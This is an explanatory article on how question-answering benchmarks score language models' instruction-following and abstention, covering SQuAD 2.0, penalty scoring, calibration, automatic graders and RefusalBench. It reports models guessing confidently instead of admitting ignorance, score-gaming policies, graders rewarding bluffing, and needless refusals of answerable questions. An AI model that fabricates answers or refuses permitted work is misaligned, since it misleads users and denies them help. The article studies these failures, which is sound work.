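# Instruction-following and admitting uncertainty in language models: how question-answering tests measure them and how models fail

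## What a question-answering test asks of a language model

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Researchers test these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions whose correct responses are decided in advance. Besides knowledge, many benchmarks measure instruction-following, which means meeting the prompt's requirements for the content, source, form or order of the answer. They also measure whether a model admits when the answer is unknown or cannot be worked out from the information it has. These two skills overlap because prompts often include an instruction about what to write when the answer is missing.

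### The parts of a test item

A single test item has up to four parts: a question, a context (usually one or more documents), an instruction on how to answer, and an expected response. The grader compares the model's reply with the expected response, which the model never sees. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, used a simple prompt: one sentence of instruction, then some passages from Wikipedia, then the question.

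Real instructions are often more demanding. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of factual tests from Google, includes an item whose context compares free-market, command and mixed economies. The question is "which famous economists are mentioned?" The instruction forbids outside knowledge and requires headed sections, each with exactly three bullet points. The model has to follow this format even though it is awkward for a list of names.

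An invented item will serve for the rest of these definitions. The context is a short company notice:

> Marlow Instruments announces that its chief executive will retire on 30 June after eleven years in the post. The finance director, Dana Whitlock, will lead the company until the board appoints a successor.

The question is "What is the name of the retiring chief executive?" Under the instruction, the model must answer only from the notice and reply in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields that other programs can read, with a single field called "name". If the notice does not contain the answer, the model must write NOT FOUND in that field. The notice omits the name, so the expected response is `{"name": "NOT FOUND"}`.

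Demands like these are common in business software. *FireBench* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models meet them, because a reply in the wrong format can break the program that reads it, even when the answer is right. One of its prompts includes a multiple-choice chemistry problem and an instruction to reply exactly "Answer: Skip" if the model cannot solve it or is not sure.

### Tests with a document and tests of memory

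Without the notice, the same question tests the model's memory, because the model can draw only on what it learned in training. The best-known test of this kind is SimpleQA, which OpenAI released with the paper *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cleaned it up in *SimpleQA Verified* and cut it from 4,326 questions to 1,000. A typical question asks which university awarded David Hibbett his Bachelor of Arts degree. Models scored almost perfectly when Haas and colleagues gave them search tools, so the test measures memory only when search is off.

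Models that do well on one kind of test do not reliably do well on the other. Cheng and colleagues ran both on the same models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on long answers that had to rest on a supplied document and 30.7% on short questions from memory. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The percentages are not comparable across the two tests, because the memory test includes only questions that five other models had all got wrong. The reversal in the two models' ranking is harder to explain by that selection.

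In retrieval-augmented generation, which falls between the two, a system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Adlakha and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. A search component, the retriever, looked through 21 million Wikipedia passages and passed eight of them to the model with the question. A wrong answer may mean that the retriever missed the right passage or that the model misread it. To isolate misreading, Adlakha and colleagues had people judge correctness only on cases where the retrieved passages included the right one. Other tests let the model run its own searches. The search part of the FACTS suite gives every model the same search engine, so differences in the tool do not affect the comparison.

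A question is unanswerable if the available information permits no definite answer. When a question is about a document, this depends only on the question and the document. Nobody can extract the chief executive's name from the Marlow notice, for example. In a test like SimpleQA, every question has an answer, so whether a model should decline depends on what it knows, which the grader cannot look up. Zhang and colleagues test this by asking each hard question twice, once plainly and once with permission to decline. The model passes if it answers correctly the first time and does not decline the second time, or if it answers wrongly the first time and then declines.

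### Abstention and the four outcomes

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the answer is unknown or cannot be determined. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much prednisone to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner has left out. A good reply points out the gap or asks for the weight, and either counts as abstention even without a flat "I don't know".

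*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention more broadly, as any refusal to answer a query, and lists three grounds for it. The question may be unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values, as with a request for help in harming someone. In the survey's formal definition, a system designer rates each ground from 0 to 1, and a zero on any of them requires full abstention. Ratings in between lead to partial abstention, such as a reply that says the model doesn't know and then offers a guess. The survey counts ignoring or rewording the question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention.

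For question-answering tests, the third ground is a distraction. A model that declines to explain how to build a bomb may know the answer, so its refusal is no evidence about whether it can recognise the limits of its information. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore separate refusals on grounds of policy, safety or copyright from abstention. Software also separates the two. OpenAI lets developers require a model's replies to follow a JSON layout they choose, and its *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a separate "refusal" value, outside that layout, for unsafe requests. NOT FOUND in the Marlow item belongs inside the layout, in the field where the name would have gone, because it is the answer the instruction calls for.

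Crossing the two kinds of question with the two kinds of response gives four outcomes.

| | The model answers | The model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Correct or wrong answer | Needless abstention |
| **Unanswerable question** | Missed abstention | Correct abstention |

If the Marlow item had asked who will lead the company in the interim, Dana Whitlock would be a correct answer and NOT FOUND would be a needless abstention. The top left cell holds both right and wrong answers, so Wen and colleagues split it, making five cells in total. Benchmarks differ in how many points they give for each cell.

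A test that uses only answerable or only unanswerable questions can mislead badly. Adlakha and colleagues gave four models passages that did not contain the answer. Two of them, Flan-T5 and Alpaca, never abstained under the original instruction, so the researchers added a sentence telling the models to respond "I don't know" when the passage lacked the answer. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 then abstained 98.4% of the time and Llama-2 97.8%. But when the passage did contain the answer, the same instruction still led GPT-3.5 to abstain on 47.4% of questions and Llama-2 on 57.8%. Alpaca abstained on none in either condition. These models are small or old, so the results don't show how current models perform, but tests still need both kinds of question. A short guide for practitioners, *How do we evaluate a model's ability to express uncertainty* (2025), recommends roughly equal numbers of each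 for this reason.

### From reading comprehension to instructed models

Unanswerable questions became a mainstream part of this research in 2018. In the leading reading comprehension test at the time, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD), systems answered questions about a paragraph that always contained the answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, pointed out that a system could therefore do well by picking the phrase that seemed most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. Their new version, SQuAD 2.0, added 53,775 unanswerable questions.

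Paid workers wrote these questions. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty on whaling and, just after it, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, so the Act is the plausible wrong answer. In the Marlow notice, the plausible wrong answer is Dana Whitlock, a senior person at the right company.

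The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0 scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, while people scored 89.5. A system that abstained on every question would have scored 48.9. The same design as the best system had scored 85.8 on the earlier version of SQuAD. About half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both systems and people, matched the planted answer exactly. When the researchers inspected 100 of the unanswerable questions, they found that 7 were answerable. The dataset was still in use in 2025, when Kirichenko and colleagues included it among their 20 datasets.

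Developers trained the systems of 2018 on SQuAD itself and gave them no written instructions. Each system estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained above a set threshold. A tester can now ask a model to abstain with a single sentence in the prompt because of post-training, the stages that follow once a model has learned to predict text. As Kirichenko and colleagues describe the usual sequence, developers first fine-tune the model on examples so that it follows instructions, then adjust it towards responses that people prefer, and more recently reward it for correct solutions to problems that a program can check, such as those in mathematics. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Because post-trained models respond to written instructions, a test result can depend on how the instruction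 is worded. Flan-T5 never abstained under the first instruction that Adlakha and colleagues tried, but once the instruction mentioned "I don't know" it abstained on 92% of the Natural Questions items whose passage lacked the answer.

Instruction-following models also complicate scoring because they write more than the question asks for. When Adlakha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 where the band One Direction are from, it gave London, matching the reference answer "London, England", and added Mullingar, in Ireland. The addition is true, but the supplied passages don't support it. The researchers therefore judged separately whether a response met the user's need for information (correctness) and whether the supplied text stated or implied what the response contained (faithfulness).

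On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than Flan-T5 on correctness: its responses contained 58% of the words in the reference answers, against 54% for Flan-T5. Flan-T5 scored higher on faithfulness. When the models were given the right passage, 94% of the words in Flan-T5's responses also appeared in that passage, against 65.5% for GPT-3.5. Some of that gap probably comes from GPT-3.5's fuller sentences, which add harmless extra words. Human judges looked at 544 responses from all four models and found 85.3% fully supported by the passage, 9% partly supported and 5.7% not supported.

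Faithfulness alone is not enough either, because a model could stay faithful by saying almost nothing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the earlier Google benchmark that became the document part of the FACTS suite, therefore uses automated judges to disqualify any response that does not fulfil the user's request. The judges then check whether the document supports the remaining responses.

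### Five replies to the company notice

Suppose that five models receive the Marlow item, and that the retiring chief executive is Ruth Calloway, whose name appeared in some models' training text.

| Reply | Uses only what the notice supports | One JSON field | NOT FOUND for a missing name |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "NOT FOUND"}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The notice does not name the chief executive. | Yes | No | In substance only |
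| `{"name": "Dana Whitlock"}` | No | Yes | No |
| `{"name": "Ruth Calloway"}` | No | Yes | No |
| `{"name": "Possibly Dana Whitlock, but the notice does not name the chief executive"}` | No | Yes | No |

The first reply is the correct abstention. The second is just as honest and would satisfy a human reader, but a program that parses JSON cannot read it. A benchmark that measures abstention would normally accept the second reply, but one that measures formatting would not.

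"Dana Whitlock" is a guess in the correct format, and it may do the most damage in practice because nothing about it looks wrong. Software that enforces a layout doesn't prevent such guesses. OpenAI's developer guide *Structured Outputs* promises replies that fit the developer's layout, but a made-up name fits it as well as NOT FOUND does. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum titled *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a developer reported junk values in required fields when the request had supplied nothing to extract. Another user suggested adding an "insufficient_info" option to the layout so that the model can abstain. The advice is sound, though a forum thread is weak evidence of how often this happens.

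The reply "Ruth Calloway" is correct but unfaithful, in the sense of Adlakha and colleagues. A grader who checked only facts would pass it, even though it breaks the instruction to answer from the notice. This matters because a user who asked for an answer from the notice will assume that the notice contains the name, and cannot tell this reply from one based on memory that is years out of date.

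The hedged guess is the hardest to classify. Wen and colleagues would call it partial abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues count expressing uncertainty or caveats as abstaining, so their grader might well accept it. Haas and colleagues' grading rules for SimpleQA Verified are stricter. A hedged reply that settles on a wrong answer is incorrect, and one that lists several candidates without choosing counts as not attempted. Under those rules, "possibly Dana Whitlock" is incorrect. The Marlow prompt is less open to argument than any of these definitions, because it specified two exact words that the reply does not contain. A program reading the field would record the whole sentence as a name.

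## How answers and admissions of ignorance are scored

After a grader labels each reply as right, wrong or an abstention, the tester turns the labels into a score. The usual scoring methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) report three scores. They asked models 6,000 factual questions, gave them no documents or search tools, and told them that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. They sorted the replies into four groups: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). A partially correct reply is accurate but not precise enough, such as "25" when the question asks for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8.

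| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) |

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model got right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered incorrectly, rather than partially or not at all. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues call the Omniscience Index, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores the rest. It runs from −100 to 100.

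Suppose that two models take a test of 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 55 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Abstained | 0 | 35 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Hallucination rate | 40/40 = 100% | 10/45 = 22% |
| Net score | 20 | 45 |

Model A does better on accuracy, and model B does better on the other two metrics. This could happen if both models had the same knowledge but model A guessed where model B abstained. Model A's 35 guesses would then have produced 5 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Accuracy gives credit for the right answers without penalizing the wrong ones.

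### Scores for abstention and for confidence

When a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, the tester can treat abstention as a detection task, in which the model has to pick out the unanswerable ones.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Abstention recall | correct abstentions / unanswerable questions |
| Missed-abstention rate | missed abstentions / unanswerable questions (1 − recall) |
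| Needless-abstention rate | needless abstentions / answerable questions |
| Abstention precision | correct abstentions / all abstentions |
| Abstention F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) |

This F1 counts questions, whereas the F1 in SQuAD 2.0 counts overlapping words. The formula is the same.

In tests by Adlakha and colleagues, GPT-3.5 abstained on 98.4% of questions when the passage lacked the answer and on 47.4% when the passage contained it. With 100 questions of each kind, those rates would give a recall of 98%, a precision of 67% and an F1 of 80%. With nine answerable questions for every unanswerable one, precision would fall to 19% at the same rates. Recall and the needless-abstention rate would not change, so they are easier to compare across benchmarks. None of these scores measures whether the model's answers were right.

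Some tests also ask the model how confident it is. Calibration is the agreement between that stated confidence and how often the model is right, and the usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

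expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf_b is their average confidence. If model A claimed 90% confidence in all 100 of its answers and got 60 right, its error would be 0.30. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses a common variant with 20 bins that squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root of the average, which gives large gaps more weight.

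### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most well-known benchmarks report only accuracy. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models continue to guess when they are unsure. Their argument covers both where false statements come from and why later training fails to remove them.

The first half concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. They prove that a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate on the easier task, minus two correction terms that they expect to be small. One depends on the ratio of valid to invalid responses, and the other on how badly calibrated the model is. For example, no pattern links people to their birthdays,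 so a model that has not seen a person's birthday in training cannot tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

The result does not make false statements unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. Post-training could push a model in that direction, so they address why it has not fully done so in the second half of their argument.

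Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Under right-or-wrong marking, giving that answer earns p points on average and abstaining earns nothing, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) notes that even a blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice test earns 0.25 points on average. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best policy, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. The proof is short because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

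The argument so far is arithmetic, but it also assumes that developers choose training data, designs and finished models partly by their scores on popular benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues examined ten such benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to see what they reward. Nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine included MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams, SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

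The exception was WildBench, in which a language model marks replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its guidelines, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. They mention that some less prominent tests give credit for "I don't know", including a test of social bias in which it is often the correct answer.

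*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work published in *Nature*, includes a real pair of models much like A and B. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. o4-mini is ahead on accuracy, but its net score works out at about −56, against −5 for GPT-5-mini, and its hallucination rate at 97%, against 25%. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead on accuracy too, by 21.8% to 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first run was therefore due to more frequent abstention rather than less knowledge.

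### How large the penalty has to be

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model whose answer has probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p)L

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which means when p is greater than L / (1 + L). If the tester wants models to answer only above a confidence of t, setting t = L / (1 + L) and solving for L gives the penalty:

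L = t / (1 − t)

On a four-option question, a penalty of one third of a point reduces the average score of a blind guess to zero. Higher thresholds require much larger penalties. The table below applies four of these penalties to the 100-question test.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 55 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 45 | 0 |
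| 3 | 75% | −60 | 25 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −35 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Model A stays ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than one sixth of a point. If its extra answers were guesses, one in seven of them was right, and guesses with that accuracy break even at a penalty of exactly one sixth. At a penalty of 9 points, even model B would score higher by abstaining on every question.

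The net score uses a penalty of 1, so it still rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right. A model with a 51% chance of being right gains 0.02 points on average by answering. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so no fixed penalty suits every use. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a wrong weight limit for a lift.

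One proposal, called an open rubric, is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt. Some school exams already do this, and candidates adjust how much they guess. A model given the penalty can guess when there is none and abstain when it is high, so a tester can run the same questions at several penalties and see whether the model adjusts. If the penalty is hidden, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best may depend on a penalty that neither was told.

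To see how scoring affects a developer's choices, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple method for reducing errors on SimpleQA. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and abstains if they don't. This can't raise accuracy, because it only replaces answers with abstentions. With Gemini 3 Pro, the method cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the net score from 43 to 52. Accuracy also fell and the net score also rose for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

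When the prompt stated the scoring, the method helped all four models at every penalty, including zero. The zero-penalty result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers changed the method at that setting so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Gemini 3 Pro's gain there, from 71% to 73%, shows that a second attempt helps a little.

### Objections to the argument

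In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that better scoring cannot solve the problem. They say a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, only continues patterns in text and has no internal record of what information it contains, so no reward can teach it when to abstain. As evidence, they cite their own "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks a model's claims against a structured store of facts and blocks those that fail. They report that it prevented all false answers.

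The GPT-5-mini results suggest that a model has some useful information about its own knowledge, despite the success of an outside fact-checker. In the first run, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered another 62 questions in every 100 but gave only about 6 more right answers, a success rate of roughly 9%, so it had mostly abstained where it would have been wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov could reply that this is only a learned pattern of words, but users would still benefit from it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain.

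A narrower objection, made in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), seems stronger. Kalai and colleagues name two causes of false answers, missing knowledge and a reward for answering anyway, but do not separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper tries to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model knows about equally little in both cases, but the honest reply differs. Until experiments like this settle how much each cause contributes, nobody can say how far a change in scoring would reduce false answers.

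Even if the argument is right, new scoring rules may not be enough. Ravikumar calls them necessary but not sufficient. They influence which finished models look best, but they affect training only when developers also train on the benchmark, and they don't change product decisions. Wei Xing, in an article for The Conversation, argues that business incentives work against such rules, since users want confident answers and working out whether an answer is reliable takes extra computing. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with a hidden penalty is closer to ordinary use.

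### How to raise each score without knowing more

Penalties remove one incentive to guess, but every score in this section has some policy that improves it without any gain in knowledge.

| Score | Policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Guess whenever unsure | Rises with each lucky guess |
| Abstention recall, missed-abstention rate | Abstain on everything | 100% and 0%, both perfect |
| Needless-abstention rate | Never abstain | 0%, perfect |
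| Abstention precision | Abstain once, on an obviously unanswerable question | 100%, perfect |
| Abstention F1 | Abstain on everything | 67% if half the questions are unanswerable |
| Hallucination rate | Abstain on everything | 0%, perfect |
| Net score | Abstain on everything | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | Always state one's average accuracy as the confidence | 0, perfect |

Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had a net score above 0, so a model that scored 0 by abstaining on every question would have ranked fourth. The researchers acknowledge this and add that no real model came close to abstaining that often. The most cautious one still attempted 42% of the questions, and the next attempted 65%.

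Their formulas also favor vague answers. A partially correct answer lowers the hallucination rate without reducing the net score, so a model that is unsure of the digits after the decimal point scores better with "25" than with a precise figure that is probably wrong. Their questions limit this by specifying the format of the answer, but the grader still has to decide whether an answer is imprecise or wrong.

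The hallucination rate can mislead even when nobody is gaming it. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it doesn't get right, so it makes sense only alongside accuracy. A model that answers 99 questions correctly and 1 wrongly has a rate of 100%, because its only failure was a wrong answer. A model that answers none correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and abstains on 80 has a rate of 20%.

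Calibration error is the easiest of these measures to score well on with uninformative confidence levels. As Matta and colleagues show, if model A stated "60% sure" after every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but a user could not tell its good answers from its bad ones. Kalai and colleagues give two more extreme cases, both models that always state 0% confidence. The one that is always wrong has perfect calibration, and the one that is always right has the worst possible.

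Matta and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, or whether right answers receive higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that gives every answer the same confidence does no better than chance on this measure. The error also depends on how the tester obtains the confidence. On SimpleQA questions, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking had an error of 0.778 when it stated a probability in words, but 0.251 when the researchers took its confidence from how often 16 sampled answers agreed. They left out replies in which the model declined to answer, so their figures do not measure how well it abstains.

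### How far to trust an automatic grader

All these formulas assume that the labels are correct. There are usually too many responses for people to label, so most benchmarks use an automatic grader, a language model that classifies another model's responses. The reference answers can also be wrong. Ravikumar cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. A model that sensibly abstains on a faulty question scores lower than one that repeats the mistake in the answer key.

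Graders can reward the bluffing that a test is meant to discourage. Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. The same error can affect training when a similar grader sets a model's rewards. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a reward that favours length and confidence over accuracy pushes models towards detailed fabrication.

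The basic safeguard is to compare the grader's labels with those of people. Jackson and colleagues tried four models as graders and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because its labels were closest to the human ones. They also repeated the whole test ten times for a sample of models and found that the scores barely changed. That rules out random noise as a serious problem, but a grader with a consistent bias would give equally steady scores.

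In AbstentionBench, the automatic grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time, which is good enough to detect large differences between models but not small ones. If the grader misjudged answers and abstentions at the same rate, a model that truly abstained 90% of the time would appear to abstain about 80% of the time, and one that abstained 10% of the time would appear to do so about 20% of the time. Every measured gap between models would be about a quarter smaller than the true gap. Uneven mistakes would be worse because they could put two models in the wrong order, for example if the grader often misread one model's style of hedging.

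RefusalBench tests whether models decline to answer from defective documents, and it uses models to write and check its test items. The models passed 91.0% of the items they had written themselves, compared with 82.1% of those written by other models. They appear to favour their own items, which is a reason not to let a model approve its own work.

Agreement in those checks was also poor. Kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, fell as low as 0.061. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly everything passes. Two checkers who each passed 85% of items at random would agree on about 75% of them, and a kappa of 0.061 would raise that only to 76%. Even then, they would disagree on about a quarter of the test.

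## When the document lacks the answer or is defective

The Marlow notice leaves out one name, which is the simplest way for a document to leave a question unanswered. A document can also contradict itself, use a word with two meanings, or give figures for two cities when the question is about a whole country. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested how models handle six kinds of defect. They ran their experiments in June and July 2025 on models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores describe an older generation. (A separate benchmark with the same name, *RefusalBench* (2026), measures how often models refuse biology research requests, including harmless ones.)

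### How RefusalBench breaks a question that worked

Every item starts as a question that models can answer. For the one-document version, Muhamed and colleagues drew 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with the Wikipedia passage that answers it. They used only questions that all the leading models in the study had answered correctly, so if a model fails after an edit, the edit is the likely cause. The multi-document version starts from 100 questions in GaRAGe, a collection of questions with search results attached. Each question comes with ten passages, at most five of them relevant.

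A model then edits the question or the passage by following one of 176 written instructions. One instruction is to replace a proper name with a vague description, so a passage might mention only "a leading research university" when the question asks which university it was. Each edit is mild, medium or severe. A competent model should abstain after a medium or severe edit but still answer after a mild one, so the mild edits test for excessive caution.

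Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro each wrote their own version of the edits, and all four then checked every version. An item entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. The researchers justify this strict rule by the checkers' poor agreement with one another. The process produced 1,600 items with one document and 1,506 with several. About a third of the items are answerable.

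The multi-document version has an uneven mix of defects because some edits were much harder for models to write than others. It has 527 false-premise items but only 14 medium-strength ambiguous ones, so scores for some of the smaller groups are imprecise.

As a last check, an expert in computational linguistics reviewed 180 items from each version and passed 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the multi-document items. Ambiguous items had the lowest pass rates in both versions, at 88.3% and 83.3%. There was only one reviewer, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have agreed.

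Muhamed and colleagues generate items, rather than collecting them once, because a fixed test loses value when models train on it. They support this with a bound. Suppose that a tester draws n items once and keeps reusing them. The chance that the score is ever wrong by more than ε is then at most

2 × exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

Here Δ is the largest gap between a model's true average score on the items that now matter and its true average on the original kind of item. With 1,600 items, a tolerance of 5 points and no gap, the chance is below 0.1%. A gap of 3 points raises the bound to 56%, and with a gap of 5 points or more the bound guarantees nothing. A tester who writes m fresh items for every round avoids Δ, and the bound for each round is 2 × exp(−2mε²).

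The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the items are independent, and all 1,600 were derived from the same 100 questions. The advantage also depends on someone regenerating the test, but the scores that Muhamed and colleagues report come from two fixed sets.

### The six defects

The table gives a mild and a stronger example of each defect, adapted from the benchmark's catalogue of edits.

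| Defect | Mild edit: the model should answer | Stronger edit: the model should abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for the "rate" on student loans, and the passage gives only an interest rate | The question asks what colour the seal is, and the passage mentions a grey harbour seal and a red wax seal |
| Contradiction | Official records give Paris as the capital of France, and a blog gives Lyon | An archive dates a treaty to 1918, and a history book dates it to 1919 |
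| Missing information | The passage omits the month in which a law passed, but the question asks only for the year | The question asks which company Apex bought, and the passage says "a fintech rival" |
| False premise | The question wrongly calls InnoTech a Google subsidiary and asks who runs it, and the passage names its chief executive | The question asks where Jane Smith was buried, and the passage says she is alive |
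| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for total revenue, and the passage gives two quarters and their total | The question asks for a national speed limit, and the passage gives the limits in two cities |
| Request for opinion | The question asks whether a feature is common, and the passage says 80% of users have it | The question asks whether a car is expensive, and the passage gives only its price |

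Severe edits often involve a paradox, such as a switch that is on and off at the same time or a question about a married bachelor's wife.

The prompt requires the model to answer only from the passages. If a defect makes that impossible, the model must reply with only the code for that defect. Each of the six defects has its own code, and a seventh code covers anything else. Because two defects can occur together, the prompt also ranks the codes, and the model must use the highest-ranking one that applies. Among the six, false premise ranks first and missing information last.

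### How often models abstained

Muhamed and colleagues' main score, refusal accuracy, is the share of unanswerable items on which the model abstained and gave the right code. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with one document, at 73.0%. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%. OpenAI's o4-mini scored lowest of the nine leading models on that version, at 26.2%.

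The error rates differed between models. Where the paper does not state a rate, the table gives an approximate one calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Documents | Missed abstentions | Needless abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One | 4.3% | 62.8% |
| Claude models | One | about 11% | 32–42% |
| o4-mini | One | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o | Ten | about 6% | about 89% |
| Nova Premier | Ten | 53.7% | about 21% |

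GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have abstained, because it abstained on most questions. With several documents, it attempted only 49 of the 450 answerable questions, too few to be useful for this task. Nova Premier, a larger Amazon model, answered more than half of the questions it should have declined.

Among the models tested with one document, those that missed fewer abstentions tended to make more needless ones (the two error rates had a correlation of −0.78). Muhamed and colleagues' conclusion that models are forced to choose between the two errors is too strong, because a correlation between models cannot show that one model is unable to improve on both. The correlation does suggest that much of the difference between these models was in how readily they abstained, rather than in how well they could tell good documents from bad.

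Some of the needless abstentions are also open to dispute. In one mild edit in the catalogue, the question is what a Mars rover's new lidar sensor found. According to the passage, the rover found traces of water with its drill, and the expected answer is "traces of water". A careful reader would object that this was not a lidar finding. In the InnoTech example, the prompt's instructions are to use the false-premise code when a question assumes something that the passage does not support, but to use codes only when a faithful answer is impossible. A model could therefore reasonably answer or abstain.

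Disputes like this probably explain only a small part of the problem. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, break down the models' replies by type of defect. With one document, the models abstained on about 34% of answerable items on average. They used the false-premise code on 9% and the missing-information code on 21%, even though the information was there. The paper also describes models refusing to answer financial questions because "bank" has two meanings, even when the context was clear, and refusing over small differences between numbers.

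When models were given several documents, irrelevant passages also led them to misread other passages, an effect the researchers call perturbation masking. In one case, a passage about a charging foul in sport led models to misread passages about credit charges.

### Knowing when to abstain and knowing why

A model can notice that a passage does not settle a question but fail to identify what is wrong with the passage. A model that abstained on every unanswerable item and always gave "missing information" as the reason would detect every defect but diagnose them poorly. GPT-4o came fairly close to this. With one document, it gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its correct abstentions.

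The breakdown in the 2026 version separates the two skills. The next table shows averages across the nine leading models. "Abstained" means the model gave any code, and "right code" means it also identified the defect. The last row weights each defect by its number of items.

| Defect | One document: abstained | One document: right code | Several: abstained | Several: right code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
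| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 68% | 38% |
| Contradiction | 88% | 83% | 56% | 42% |
| Missing information | 89% | 88% | 43% | 29% |
| False premise | 96% | 53% | 88% | 53% |
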